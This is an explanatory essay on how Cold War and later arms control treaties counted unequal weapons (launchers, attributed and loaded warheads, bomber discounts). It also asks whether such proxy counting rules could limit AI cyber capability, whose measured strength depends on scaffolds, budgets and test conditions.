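# Counting rules for unequal weapons in past arms control, and whether they could work for AI cyber capability

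## Why treaties count weapons that are not equal

Arms control treaties are agreements between states to limit the weapons they hold. Many of the best known set numerical limits on items such as missile launchers, warheads or tanks. To apply such a limit, a treaty needs a counting rule, which defines what qualifies as one item and how much that item counts towards the limit.

Arms control treaties often count very unequal weapons as equal. A missile with one warhead and a missile with ten can each count as one launcher, and a new tank can count the same as one built thirty years earlier. Negotiators accept this knowingly. They fear a weapon's potency, meaning the military effect it could have, but they limit a proxy, something countable that stands in for that effect. Treaties applied such rules to navies in the 1920s, nuclear missiles in the 1970s and the armies of Europe in 1990. The same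 difficulty now arises with AI systems that find and exploit flaws in computer systems. The AI systems differ enormously in power, and governments have no agreed unit for them.

### The parts of a nuclear force

Most of the vocabulary comes from the nuclear talks between the United States and the Soviet Union. Long-range nuclear weapons travel on land-based intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), ballistic missiles in submarines, or heavy bombers. A launcher is the device that holds and fires a ballistic missile, such as a silo in the ground or a tube in a submarine. The warhead is the part that explodes. It comes down through the atmosphere inside a re-entry vehicle, so analysts often use the two terms interchangeably.

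A missile with multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles, or MIRVs, carries several warheads and can send each one to a separate target. The CIA's *US-USSR Offensive Strategic Force Balance Evolution and Measurement 1965-1976* (1976), a secret comparison of the two arsenals, counts a cluster of warheads as one weapon if the cluster could attack only a single target.

The *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* of 1979 (SALT II) defines several other terms. Throw-weight is the weight a missile can send towards its targets: the re-entry vehicles, the mechanism that aims and releases them, and any aids for getting past defences. The treaty defines heavy bombers mostly by naming them (the American B-52 and B-1, the Soviet Tupolev-95 and Myasishchev) and includes any later type that could do the same job. These bombers may carry air-launched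 cruise missiles, which are pilotless guided weapons that fly on aerodynamic lift. To check compliance, the two states relied on national technical means, which are a state's own satellites, radars and other sensors, used from outside the other's territory. Each state promised not to interfere with the other's.

### Why nobody counts the effect itself

Cold War planners worried about the destruction of cities and missile silos and, in Europe, about losing ground to an armoured attack. These effects depend on more than the weapons themselves. For example, the number of silos a missile force would destroy depends on how well the silos withstand blast, how accurate the warheads are, how the attacker spreads them over the targets and whether the attack comes as a surprise.

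The CIA analysts called this kind of calculation a dynamic measure, as opposed to a static measure, which adds up one characteristic across a whole force without considering targets. They described two dynamic measures, the number of silos that would survive an attack and the deaths and industrial damage that a strike would cause. They printed no figures for either because too much had changed since 1965, including their own estimates of how vulnerable the targets were. Intelligence officers had only recently understood, for example, how much one warhead's explosion could interfere with the next warhead arriving nearby. If a single agency could not keep its method consistent for eleven years, two hostile governments had little prospect of writing one into a treaty. Each would also have had to accept the other's account of how tough its silos were.

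Static measures avoid all that, but they give conflicting results. By 1976, according to the CIA's figures, the Soviet Union led in the number of missiles and bombers, in missile throw-weight and in the area its weapons could flatten. The United States led in missile warheads, in missile warheads and bomber weapons combined, and in a score for the ability to destroy hardened targets. Adding the bombers' payload to missile throw-weight turned a wide Soviet lead into rough balance. The choice of unit therefore largely determined who was ahead, and people chose the unit that suited their argument. In Time's *Arming to Disarm in the Age of Detente*, the Harvard professor Paul Doty joked that American hawks argued throw-weight and doves argued warheads.

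A treaty must also count something the other side can check. *The START Proposal* (Lowenthal 1982), an analysis for the US Congress, says the first US-Soviet agreement counted launchers partly because each state could monitor them. Silos are large, fixed and visible to satellites. When a state gives one up, it can blow the silo open and fill the hole with dirt, and the other side can see that it has done so. Warheads are harder to count because once a missile is in its silo, only a physical inspection can establish how many it carries. Lowenthal expected the Soviet Union, and perhaps the United States, to refuse such inspections. Throw-weight was harder still to monitor, since analysts had to follow a test flight from launch to re-entry and intercept the missile's radio signals, which the Soviet side sometimes encoded.

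### Three families of rule

Suppose State A has 100 missiles with one warhead each. State B also has 100 missiles, of a type that it has tested with ten warheads but loads with six. The two states have the same number of missiles, but State A has 100 warheads and State B would be counted as having 600 or 1,000, depending on whether a treaty uses the number loaded or the number tested.

The simplest rules count every item as one. If the item is the launcher, the two states are level at 100 each, and State B's extra warheads do not count toward the limit. If the item is each warhead actually on board, the count is 100 to 600, which reflects the danger better but requires someone to inspect the missiles. The United States and Russia eventually agreed to this in their 2010 treaty, which paired a count of actual loads with on-site inspections because satellites cannot show what is inside a missile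 (Pifer, 2010, *New START*).

Attribution, the second family of rules, assigns a fixed number of warheads to every missile or bomber of a type, regardless of how many each one actually carries. If that number is the most warheads the type has carried in a test, State B's missiles count as ten each, giving it a total of 1,000 to State A's 100. This rule is attractive because the other side can observe test flights. Lowenthal reported that the US defense secretary Harold Brown told senators that a missile needed 20 to 30 tests before its owner could rely on it, and that the United States could monitor enough of them to build up the data. A state could therefore hardly field a reliable ten-warhead missile without its rival noticing.

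The drawback is that the count can differ greatly from the number of warheads actually deployed. The United States had 550 Minuteman III missiles, which it had tested with seven warheads each but said it loaded with three. By that account the missiles carried 1,650 warheads, but a strict rule that counted seven per missile would have put the total at 3,850. Lowenthal thought this created a perverse incentive, since a country may as well fill its missiles if they count as full anyway. A similar gap lasted for decades. In July 2009, by Pifer's figures, the rules then in force credited the United States with more than 5,900 warheads when it deployed about 2,200.

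Negotiators can also deliberately set the attributed number low, which is called a discount. American negotiators wanted a discount for bombers, arguing that bombers are slow, face air defences and can turn back. History News Network's *Arms Control May Be Different on Paper and on the Ground* described an official photograph of a B-52 with the 20 nuclear weapons it could carry, which would count as one weapon under the 2010 treaty.

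The third family produces a weighted score: multiply each weapon by a judged quality factor, then add up. One formula the CIA used for attacks on hardened targets shows how this works. The factor, K, combines a warhead's explosive yield with its accuracy:

K = yield^(2/3) ÷ CEP²

Yield is in megatons. CEP, the circular error probable, is the radius in nautical miles of the circle around the target within which half the reliable warheads should fall. Because the formula squares the CEP, halving it multiplies K by four. Achieving the same gain by raising yield would require eight times the yield.

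If every warhead in the toy case has a yield of one megaton, and the CEP is 0.2 nautical miles for State A's warheads and 0.5 for State B's, then each of State A's warheads scores 25 and each of State B's scores 4. With the real loads, the totals are 2,500 for State A and 2,400 for State B.

| What the parties count | State A | State B |
|---|---|---|
| Launchers | 100 | 100 |
| Warheads attributed by type | 100 | 1,000 |
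| Warheads actually loaded | 100 | 600 |
| Weighted score against hardened silos | 2,500 | 2,400 |

On the last line State A is slightly ahead, with a sixth of the warheads. But the score measures only the ability to destroy silos. Accuracy matters much less against cities, and State B leads by 600 to 100 on raw megatonnage. The score can also change sharply without any new missile, warhead or silo. If State B's engineers improve the guidance and halve the CEP to 0.25, its total rises from 2,400 to 9,600. The two sides would also have to agree on the weights. CIA analysts capped the score of any single weapon at 148 and changed the exponent for small warheads, so that very accurate or very small weapons would not count for too much. Those choices may well have been sensible, but a Soviet negotiator had no reason to defer to them.

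### The treaties in order

The cases that matter most for counting rules, by year of signature, are these:

- 1922: the Washington Naval Treaty, on battleships and aircraft carriers.
- 1930: the London Naval Treaty, which extended the limits to cruisers, destroyers and submarines.
- 1972: SALT I, from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, a pair of US-Soviet agreements on missile launchers and on defences against missiles.
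- 1979: SALT II, with limits on launchers and bombers and lower ones for those with MIRVs or long-range cruise missiles.
- 1990: the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE), on tanks, armoured combat vehicles, artillery, combat aircraft and attack helicopters.
- 1991: START I, the first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty, on missiles, bombers and the warheads attributed to them.
- 2010: New START, its successor between the United States and Russia.

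SALT II never had full legal force, because neither state ratified it. Both still honoured its terms until 1986, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II* (2022).

### A capability without a yield

AI cyber capability is an AI system's ability to find and exploit flaws in computer systems, using the tools its operator provides. It has no counterpart to explosive yield. A one-megaton warhead releases the same energy wherever it explodes, so both sides can start from that figure even though the damage varies with the target. For an AI system, even the starting figure depends on the target, the scaffold (the software, tools and instructions that let the model act) and the operator. An attack that works on a neglected network may fail on one whose owners have repaired the flaw or are watching for intruders. The operator decides how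 long the system may run and how much computing to pay for.

AI systems clearly differ in potency. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, built a simulated company network called Zero Energy as its hardest cyber test. According to the institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), those two OpenAI models solved the test in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt. A treaty that counted models would count each of the three as one. The test conditions also affected the result. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) listed some of these conditions: the testers had switched off the model's safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start.

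Unlike a megaton figure, a measurement of AI cyber capability depends on the conditions of the test. The AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimates that the model Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take a human expert 16 minutes. That estimate is for the testers' own setup, tasks like those in their collection, and a budget of 2.5 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. The testers chose that low cap to keep models comparable, and said that it understates what the models can do. In their simulated networks, they allowed up to 100 million tokens and judged that performance would probably still improve beyond that.

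Changing the scaffold can also change the result. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) bases its argument on the gap between what one model achieved alone and what it achieved against the same target inside a purpose-built framework. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions outsiders who reportedly used scaffolds to get more cyber capability from some models than pre-release testing had measured.

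Observing weapons from outside is no easier. Lamberth and Scharre noted in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* that a "smart" weapon can look like a "dumb" one, and that a state could update a weapon's software after the inspectors leave. For cyber weapons, there may be nothing to photograph. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Are There No Cyber Arms Control Agreements?* identified the nearest equivalent of the spy satellite as espionage inside the other state's networks, which is a much more hostile act than taking pictures from orbit.

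None of this rules out a treaty, because the older treaties did not measure potency either. Negotiators chose something cruder that both sides could count, and sometimes accepted totals more than double the real ones. Lamberth and Scharre pointed out that several Cold War treaties restricted whole classes of missile because nobody could easily verify which ones had nuclear warheads, and they suggested that for AI, states might limit physical computing hardware. But a missile's size limits what it can carry, and rival states can watch its tests, whereas a trained model can become more capable later through a better scaffold or a larger budget, with no outward sign. Whether states could still limit AI cyber capability by counting a crude proxy, as they limited missiles by counting launchers, depends first on how much error the old rules tolerated.

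## The treaty texts on missiles with several warheads

Between 1972 and 2010, the United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia, counted missiles in four different ways. They first counted only launchers and ended by counting the warheads on each missile. The counts became more accurate, though the error also switched between undercounting and overcounting.

### SALT I: launchers only

The 1972 agreement on offensive missiles was a five-year freeze. Each side promised not to start building more fixed ICBM launchers after 1 July 1972, and to add submarine launchers only if it scrapped the same number of older ones. The official American narrative in Aerospace Corporation's *Interim Agreement* (2021) gives the numbers.

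| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Land-based launchers at signature | 1,054 | 1,618 (estimate, including some under construction) |
| Submarine launchers, base level | 656 | 740 |
| Submarine launchers, ceiling | 710 | 950 |
| Modern missile submarines, ceiling | 44 | 62 |

At the base level, the Soviet Union had 2,358 launchers on land and at sea, and the United States had 1,710. The United States accepted this gap partly because it expected a larger one. According to *Special SALT BriefNotes* (1972), a set of American briefing notes, the Soviet Union was building eight or nine missile submarines a year and could have had 80 to 85 modern ones within five years. The United States had no submarine building programme under way to match that.

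The agreement set no limit on warheads. It let both sides modernise and replace their missiles, so a state could replace a single-warhead missile with one carrying three and still report the same total. Counting launchers therefore understated the number of warheads, especially for the side with more MIRVs. The United States had more at the time, so the launcher count hid its lead in missile warheads.

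Most of this follows from what each side could see. The agreement relied on national technical means alone, which could find silos but not warheads. Both states promised not to hide things deliberately, and the American delegation added that this promise covered submarines being fitted out or at berth, where a roof would block a satellite's view. The Americans also wanted to ban missiles on trucks because they would be difficult to verify, but the Soviet side refused and the agreement left them out. The United States then announced on its own that it would regard deploying such missiles as inconsistent with the agreement's objectives.

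The negotiators did try to limit the power of missiles indirectly, by restricting their size. Neither side could convert a launcher for light or older missiles into one for modern heavy missiles, a rule the Americans aimed at the SS-9, then the largest Soviet missile. But the two sides never agreed on what a heavy missile was. The United States declared that it would treat as heavy any missile with a volume "significantly greater" than that of the largest light missile in service, and hoped that Moscow would take note. The two sides also agreed that the dimensions of a rebuilt silo could grow by no more than 10 to 15 percent. This wording was loose enough to let a silo become 15 percent wider and 15 percent deeper, increasing its volume by about 52 percent.

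### SALT II: once tested, always counted

SALT II kept the launcher as its unit but sorted launchers into classes. President Gerald Ford and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev had settled the two main numbers at Vladivostok in November 1974, according to Aerospace Corporation's *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (2021), and the treaty of 1979 added more beneath them. The ceilings sat one inside another:

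- 2,400 launchers and heavy bombers in all, falling to 2,250 during 1981.
- Within that, 1,320 launchers of MIRVed missiles and bombers with long-range cruise missiles.
- Within that, 1,200 launchers of MIRVed missiles.
- Within that, 820 launchers of MIRVed land-based missiles.

Within these ceilings each state could choose its own mix, subject to a continuing ban on new fixed ICBM launchers. The overall ceiling of 2,250 would have forced the Soviet Union to cut its forces. Lowenthal put its missile launchers at 2,348 in December 1979, so it would have had to give up 98 of them even if it had scrapped every bomber. The gap of 120 between the 1,320 and 1,200 ceilings was meant for bombers. President Jimmy Carter told the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, in September 1977 that he needed this gap to offset the Soviet advantage in very large missiles. Gromyko held out for 1,250 that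 evening, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*, but Carter's number went into the treaty.

Separate ceilings for MIRVed missiles required a way to decide which launchers held them. Outsiders could not see how many warheads a missile carried once it was in its silo, and four Soviet types had flown both with one warhead and with several: the land-based SS-17, SS-18 and SS-19 and the submarine-launched SS-N-18. The Soviet Union could have claimed that any given silo held the single-warhead version, and the United States could not have checked.

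SALT II adopted the type rule, which American negotiators had urged for years. Lowenthal quotes its usual short form, "Once MIRVed, all MIRVed." NTI's *SALT II Text* (1979) sets out the rule in two parts. A missile type counts as MIRVed if its owner has ever flight-tested it with two or more independently targetable re-entry vehicles, even if the owner has also tested it with one. And if a state has tested a launcher with a MIRVed missile, "all launchers of that type shall be considered" to have been tested that way. If even one silo contains or fires a MIRVed missile, all launchers of that type count as MIRVed launchers, except those used for tests and training.

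The United States could not see inside silos, so it stopped asking what they held and relied on flight tests instead. When a missile releases several re-entry vehicles towards separate points, the other side's radars can observe it, even if the flight stays over its owner's territory. This method overcounted, because an SS-18 with one warhead took up a place under the 820 ceiling just as one with ten did. The text applied equally to both states, but the burden fell more heavily on the Soviet Union, since the treaty's descriptions record single-warhead tests for all four Soviet MIRVed types and for none of the three American ones.

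### The silos at Derazhnya and Pervomaysk

The type rule was hardest to apply at two missile fields in Ukraine. According to a US intelligence estimate in the archive of The Black Vault, the fields had 120 launchers for the SS-11 missile in October 1972, possibly meant for targets in Europe. By 1976 they had 180 launchers, all of the kind that American analysts associated with the newer, MIRVed SS-19. Some of these launchers still held SS-11s, which did not carry MIRVs. In *Memorandum From the Director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency*, Fred Iklé told US Secretary of State Henry Kissinger that there was "no hard evidence on the mix".

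Iklé's news was still good, because Soviet negotiators in Geneva had just agreed to count every SS-17, SS-18 and SS-19 launcher as MIRVed, except at those two fields, which they wanted treated as a special case. They said that most of the launchers there held non-MIRVed missiles. If that was true, a strict count would include at least 91 Soviet launchers that were not MIRVed.

A year later Gromyko complained to Carter that the question was "artificially contrived". He said American satellites could tell the two kinds of launcher apart by features that nobody had hidden. Then he gave way and agreed to put all 180 launchers in the two areas under the 820 ceiling, which took up more than a fifth of it. He called the decision painful and linked it to Carter's statement that the Soviet Union could put MIRVs on as many of its heavy missiles as it liked. One sentence in the treaty names the two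 areas and counts every ICBM launcher in them.

It is hard to say from this record whether the Americans could not tell the silos apart or preferred not to depend on being able to. Either way, the Soviet Union accepted a count it said was wrong in exchange for something else it wanted.

To prevent a repeat, the negotiators also agreed that launchers for MIRVed missiles built or substantially altered after the treaty entered into force had to look different from other launchers on the outside. The submarines that carried them had to look different too. Where an outward difference would not be enough, the negotiators banned the missile. The Soviet SS-16 was a single-warhead ICBM that seemed to share components with the SS-20, a shorter-range missile outside the treaty. The United States expected great difficulty in telling the two apart once deployed, so the Soviet Union agreed not to produce,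 test or deploy the SS-16.

### Caps on each missile

The type rule determined which launchers counted as MIRVed, but not how many warheads each launcher's missile carried. SALT II limited how many warheads a single missile could carry, based on flight tests up to 1 May 1979, but it set no ceiling on total warheads.

| Missile | Most re-entry vehicles in a test | Limit under SALT II |
|---|---|---|
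| Minuteman III (US, land) | 7 | 7, with a promise of 3 |
| SS-17 (Soviet, land) | 4 | 4 |
| SS-19 (Soviet, land) | 6 | 6 |
| SS-18 (Soviet, land) | 10 | 10 |
| Trident C-4 (US, submarine) | 7 | 14 |
| SS-N-18 (Soviet, submarine) | 7 | 14 |
| Poseidon C-3 (US, submarine) | 14 | 14 |

Land-based missiles could not carry more warheads than had already been tested on their own type. For submarine missiles, the limit was fourteen, the highest number either side had tested, so a Trident could in principle have doubled its load. The Minuteman III was an exception, because the United States undertook not to test or deploy it with more than its existing three warheads while the treaty lasted. Satellites could not confirm that the United States was keeping this promise.

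A cap based on tests gives a state an incentive to practise releasing extra warheads without appearing to. A missile can perform the manoeuvres for aiming and releasing a warhead without actually releasing one. Lowenthal noted reports that the Soviet Union had tested the SS-18 in a way that would allow it to dispense fourteen re-entry vehicles, four more than its official figure. SALT II addressed this by limiting the number of release procedures in a test. From May 1979, no test could include more of them than the missile's permitted number of warheads, whether or not any warhead was released.

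The treaty also had rules on weight, because a state could get around the cap by using lighter re-entry vehicles to make room for more. A state could not fit an existing type of multiple-warhead ICBM with re-entry vehicles lighter than the lightest it had already tested on that type. If an existing type of ICBM flew with a single re-entry vehicle and a device for aiming it, the re-entry vehicle had to make up at least half of the throw-weight. Otherwise, a state could have flown a large missile with one small warhead and a lot of room for more.

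The parties then had to stop either side from using new designs to escape its testing record. Carter had wanted a broader freeze on new ICBMs than the treaty imposed. He pointed out to Gromyko that a state could test a new rocket and later install MIRVs it had already proved on another one. Gromyko was unimpressed and asked since when the United States had been a technically underdeveloped country. The treaty allowed each side to test and deploy one new type of light ICBM, with no more than ten warheads. A missile was "new" if it differed from earlier ones in its number of stages or type of fuel, or by more than five percent in length, diameter, launch-weight or throw-weight.

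Launch-weight is the weight of the whole loaded missile at take-off, and SALT II used it together with throw-weight to set two thresholds. A missile was heavy if it exceeded the SS-19, the heaviest light ICBM then in service, by either measure, and neither party could build an ICBM that exceeded the SS-18, the heaviest heavy one. The treaty names both missiles, but its articles give no figure in kilograms for either. The parties could therefore agree that nothing should be bigger than the SS-18 without first agreeing on how big it was. The first threshold also supplied the definition of a heavy missile that negotiators had failed to agree on in 1972.

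The treaty also tightened the silo rule. A rebuilt silo's internal volume could grow by no more than 32 percent, which is the increase from making a silo 15 percent wider without deepening it.

Each side had to be able to read the signals from the other's missile tests to enforce these rules. SALT II allowed a state to encrypt those radio signals unless this impeded verification. A state could therefore keep encrypting and argue about which signals were needed for verification. The two governments also exchanged figures on their own forces, but according to the Aerospace Corporation narrative, the United States did not rely on the Soviet figures to check compliance.

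Even with all these caps, the treaty's unit remained crude. A state that filled its 820 places with SS-17s would have reached the limit with 3,280 warheads, while one that managed to fill them with ten-warhead missiles would have reached the same limit with 8,200.

### START I: warheads by multiplication

START I was the first of these treaties to limit warheads directly, and it counted them by attribution. The parties counted launchers, assumed that each held one missile, and multiplied by the number of warheads attributed to that missile type. This was usually the largest number the type had been tested with, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2022), and the two states listed the numbers in a shared database. Attribution extended the earlier type rule, because flight tests now usually determined how many warheads a missile counted for, as well as whether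 it counted as MIRVed.

Seven years after entry into force, each side had to be within these limits, according to NTI's *START I Treaty*:

| What the limit covers | Ceiling |
|---|---|
| Deployed missiles with their launchers, plus heavy bombers | 1,600 |
| Heavy ICBMs within that number | 154 |
| All attributed warheads | 6,000 |
| Warheads attributed to ballistic missiles | 4,900 |
| Warheads attributed to heavy ICBMs | 1,540 |
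| Warheads attributed to mobile ICBMs | 1,100 |
| Total throw-weight of deployed ballistic missiles | 3,600 tonnes |

The two heavy missile figures set the same limit, since 154 missiles at ten warheads each make 1,540. Only the Soviet Union had such missiles, and the sub-limit halved the warheads on them. The 1,100 warheads between 4,900 and 6,000 were for bombers, which had much more lenient counting rules.

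SALT II had limited the size of individual missiles. START added a ceiling on their total throw-weight, after a long political fight over the measure. In practice, the ceiling constrained only the Soviet Union. Lowenthal's figures from 1982, converted from pounds, give about 4,515 tonnes for Soviet land-based missiles and about 1,007 for American ones. The Soviet Union was therefore well over the 3,600-tonne ceiling even without its submarine missiles, while American land-based throw-weight alone could have more than tripled without reaching it. To let each side calculate throw-weight, the treaty dropped the earlier compromise on encryption and, as Arms Control Association's *START I at a Glance* (2022) reports, banned any encryption or jamming of signals from test launches.

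#### The formula for new types

Attribution by testing has an obvious weakness. A state could build a big missile, test it with a few warheads, get a low number into the database, and add the rest in a crisis. For new missile types, START therefore set a floor based on what the missile could lift:

attributed warheads ≥ (40% of throw-weight) ÷ (weight of the lightest re-entry vehicle tested on that type), rounded down

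A new missile with a throw-weight of 4,100 kg and a lightest tested re-entry vehicle of 200 kg counts as at least eight warheads, because 40 percent of the throw-weight is 1,640 kg, and 1,640 divided by 200 is 8.2. It counts as eight even if its owner has tested it with only five warheads. The tested maximum applies whenever it is higher than this minimum, so a missile tested with ten counts as ten.

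The floor rises if the warheads get smaller. If the owner later flies the same missile with a re-entry vehicle of 150 kg, the formula gives 10.9, and every missile of the type counts as having at least ten warheads. The formula also covered new missiles with a single warhead. For one with a throw-weight of 1,000 kg and a re-entry vehicle of 150 kg, the result would be 2.7, and the missile would count as having two warheads even if its owner had never flown it with more than one.

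The formula applied automatically to a multiple-warhead missile only if its front section followed an existing design. If the front section was fundamentally new, the parties had to agree in a joint commission whether to use the formula. Until they did, the missile was counted as carrying the highest number of warheads it had been tested with. Each side could have no more than two missile types with fundamentally new front sections. As in SALT II, a simulated release during a test counted as a warhead.

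#### Warheads that were not there

START overcounted missile warheads, sometimes by a great deal. An empty silo still counted as a full one until its owner destroyed it by explosion or excavation. By 2005 the United States had emptied 50 silos of its ten-warhead Peacekeeper missile but did not destroy the silos, so they still counted as 500 warheads. It also converted four Trident submarines to carry conventional cruise missiles. Because it had not cut out the missile compartments, each submarine still counted as 24 missiles with eight warheads apiece, or 768 warheads for the four.

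In total, the count included 1,268 warheads for missiles that were no longer deployed, about a third of the gap between attributed and deployed American warheads in Pifer's figures for 2009. The United States could have removed them from the count by cutting up the hardware, but evidently did not think the lower number was worth the expense.

Counting launchers was not enough for mobile missiles, because a launch truck can in principle be reloaded after firing. START limited each side to 250 spare mobile missiles, recorded the serial number of every mobile missile, and let inspectors stationed at the factory gate count missiles as they left. Inspectors could also visit bases at short notice and look at the front end of a missile. The Arms Control Association counts 335 inspections by the United States and 243 by Russia in the treaty's first seven years.

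### Downloading

A state that wanted to keep its missiles but lower its warhead count could remove some of the warheads, which is called downloading. START allowed this only within tight limits, because a state could easily store the removed warheads and put them back later.

Such a return, or re-uploading, could allow what analysts call break-out, in which a state adds weapons quickly enough to upset the balance before the other side can respond. For example, a missile built for eight warheads but carrying four has room for four more. Lowenthal pointed out in 1982 that deep cuts make break-out more dangerous, because it takes fewer extra warheads to matter when both sides have fewer to begin with.

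START dealt with this in several ways, all of them in NTI's treaty text:

- Neither side could take more than 1,250 warheads off its count at any one time, and no more than 500 of those could come from types other than the Minuteman III.
- The United States could download the Minuteman III and two other types. The Soviet Union could download two types in addition to the SS-N-18, for which the treaty had its own allowance.
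- Except for the Minuteman III, which had rules of its own, no missile could drop by more than four warheads.
- Missiles of one type with different attributed numbers could not share an ICBM base, and in the case of submarine missiles could not operate from bases on the same ocean.

The last rule helped inspectors. At any base there was one number per missile type, and a single missile above it was a violation.

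The downloading rules required a state that removed more than two warheads from a missile to destroy its platform, the plate inside the nose on which the re-entry vehicles sit, and fit a new one. For the Minuteman III, this applied after any reduction. Putting the warheads back then meant manufacturing platforms again, which takes time and might attract attention. For other types, a state could remove one or two warheads and keep the old platform, so it could put those warheads back without making a new one. The rules did not require states to destroy the removed warheads.

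Downloading also restricted future designs. If a state reduced one of its ICBM types, other than the Minuteman III, to four warheads, it could not attribute more than four to any new ICBM. The same rule applied to submarine missiles. Without it, a government could have received credit for reducing its old missiles while preparing a replacement with many warheads.

### New START: the load on each missile

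New START, signed in April 2010, stopped attributing a fixed number of warheads to each type of missile. It limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers in total, including non-deployed ones. Each deployed ballistic missile counted as the number of re-entry vehicles it carried, so two missiles of the same type in neighbouring silos could count as one warhead and three warheads. Each deployed bomber still counted as a fixed number of warheads, regardless of how many it carried.

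The total came from each state's own declaration, updated every six months, rather than from an inspection of the whole force. The other side could check the declaration through what the treaty called Type One inspections, up to ten a year, at bases with missiles, submarines or bombers. According to the Congressional Research Service, on arrival the inspectors received a list of how many warheads each missile at the base carried, and only then chose a missile to inspect. The hosts opened it, and the number of re-entry vehicles inside had to match the list. The hosts could cover the re-entry vehicles to protect their design, as long as the inspectors could still count them.

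The hosts committed to what they had declared before they knew which missile the inspectors would pick, so any visit could expose a false list. Suppose one missile in ten carried an undeclared warhead and the inspectors chose at random from the whole force. One inspection would have a 10 percent chance of catching the deception. Ten inspections would have a chance of 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 percent, and twenty would have a chance of about 88 percent. Cheating on one or two missiles would probably go unnoticed for years, but it would gain very little. In practice the odds of detection were somewhat lower, because inspectors could spend a visit on bombers.

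START's inspectors had also looked under nose cones, but they checked only that a missile carried no more warheads than the number attributed to its type. A missile carrying half that number passed inspection and still counted as having the full number. New START's inspectors checked that a missile carried exactly the number of warheads declared for that missile, so each country had to disclose how its missiles were loaded at each base.

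Better access for inspectors also made it easier to remove launchers from the count. The four converted submarines stopped counting once Russian inspectors had the right to examine them and confirm that their tubes could no longer launch ballistic missiles. A state could retire a silo by filling it with gravel. It could also disable some of a submarine's tubes while keeping missiles in the others, a change that satellites could not have verified.

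### What closer access bought, and what it did not

These rules could produce very different counts for the Soviet SS-18 force of the early 1980s. Lowenthal's estimates imply 308 missiles carrying 2,108 warheads. Fifty-eight of the missiles had a single warhead, most had eight and a few had ten. The counts below apply each treaty's rule to this force, setting aside the treaties' ceilings.

| Rule | Count for the 308 missiles | What the other side had to observe |
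|---|---|---|
| SALT I | 308 launchers | The silos |
| SALT II | 308 launchers of MIRVed missiles | The silos and the test flights |
| START I | 3,080 warheads | The silos, the tests and a sample of missiles, to see that none exceeded ten |
| New START | 2,108 warheads | A declared load for each missile, and a sample to see that it was right |

Each refinement of the counting rules required a new kind of observation. Silos could be counted from satellite images, and warheads could be counted by missile type from recordings of test flights. Counting the warheads actually loaded required inspectors to stand next to an open missile. In 1982 Lowenthal doubted that either state would tolerate such visits, but by 1991 both had signed a treaty that provided for them.

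Access was not enough to end attribution, however, since START kept it even though inspectors could already count the re-entry vehicles on a missile. According to the Congressional Research Service account, the later change was largely political, because by 2010 the two governments worried less about evasion schemes and the United States wanted the freedom to arrange its own forces. The two countries dropped START's sub-limits and its throw-weight ceiling at the same time.

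Treaties sometimes adopted a finer unit before inspectors had better access. The Moscow Treaty of 2002 limited each side to between 1,700 and 2,200 deployed strategic warheads but contained no counting rule. The United States counted bomber weapons stored near their aircraft, and Russia did not. Each government decided for itself which warheads counted toward the limit, and it had to report its total only once, on the last day of 2012.

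The exact count also left out warheads that could be added later. The figure of 3,080 for the SS-18s overstates what they carried, but it fairly represents what they could have carried fully loaded. The figure of 2,108 is right on the day of the inspection but omits the other 972 they had room for. New START accepted that trade-off for every ballistic missile it covered. The United States planned in 2010 to keep one warhead on each of its land-based missiles, including Minuteman IIIs that had once carried three, and the new rule counted each of those missiles as one warhead.

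## The treaty texts on bombers

New START's exact count applied only to missiles, and earlier treaties had also been more lenient on bombers. SALT I left bombers out, as the Heritage Foundation's *The Soviet Backfire Bomber* noted in 1978, and SALT II and START I both counted them well below their capacity.

### The case for a discount

Most of the errors in counting missiles came from what the other side could not see. For bombers, the United States asked for a rule that undercounted their weapons. It argued that bombers are slow, can turn back and face air defences, which, as Pifer notes, no treaty limited. A ballistic missile takes about half an hour to fly between the two countries, and nobody can recall it, so a government planning a surprise attack would rely on missiles. Moving its weapons from missiles to bombers would make it less able to carry out such an attack, even with the same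 number of weapons.

SALT II applied the same reasoning to long-range ballistic missiles launched from aircraft, which neither side had deployed. A bomber with 20 cruise missiles counted as one, but a bomber equipped only for four of these ballistic missiles would have counted as four, because in NTI's text of the treaty the parties counted the missiles and not the plane.

There was also a practical reason, at least by 2010. Neither country kept nuclear weapons aboard its bombers in peacetime, so counting only the weapons on board would have given a total of zero. Counting the weapons stored nearby would have required letting inspectors into the bunkers.

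The discount favoured the United States, however, which declared 573 heavy bombers to the Soviet Union's 156 in the figures exchanged at the signing of SALT II, reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists (1979). Cruise missiles weakened the argument about air defences. A bomber can release them far from the target, without flying through the defences, and the missiles are small, fly low and are hard to find on radar. Both SALT II and START I were therefore stricter with bombers that carried long-range cruise missiles than with those that carried only bombs.

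### SALT II: one bomber, one launcher

In SALT II, a heavy bomber counted as one towards the overall ceiling, just as a missile launcher did. If it was equipped for cruise missiles with a range above 600 kilometres, it also counted towards a combined ceiling of 1,320 on such bombers and MIRVed missiles. MIRVed missiles could make up only 1,200 of that total, so each side could have 120 cruise-missile bombers without giving up any MIRVed missiles. Each additional cruise-missile bomber reduced the number of MIRVed missiles allowed by one.

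The United States reached that point in November 1986, when its 131st B-52 with cruise missiles landed at a Texas air base and took the American total over 1,320, according to the Los Angeles Times' *B-52 Deployment Breaks SALT Pact*. This implies that it then had 1,190 launchers of MIRVed missiles.

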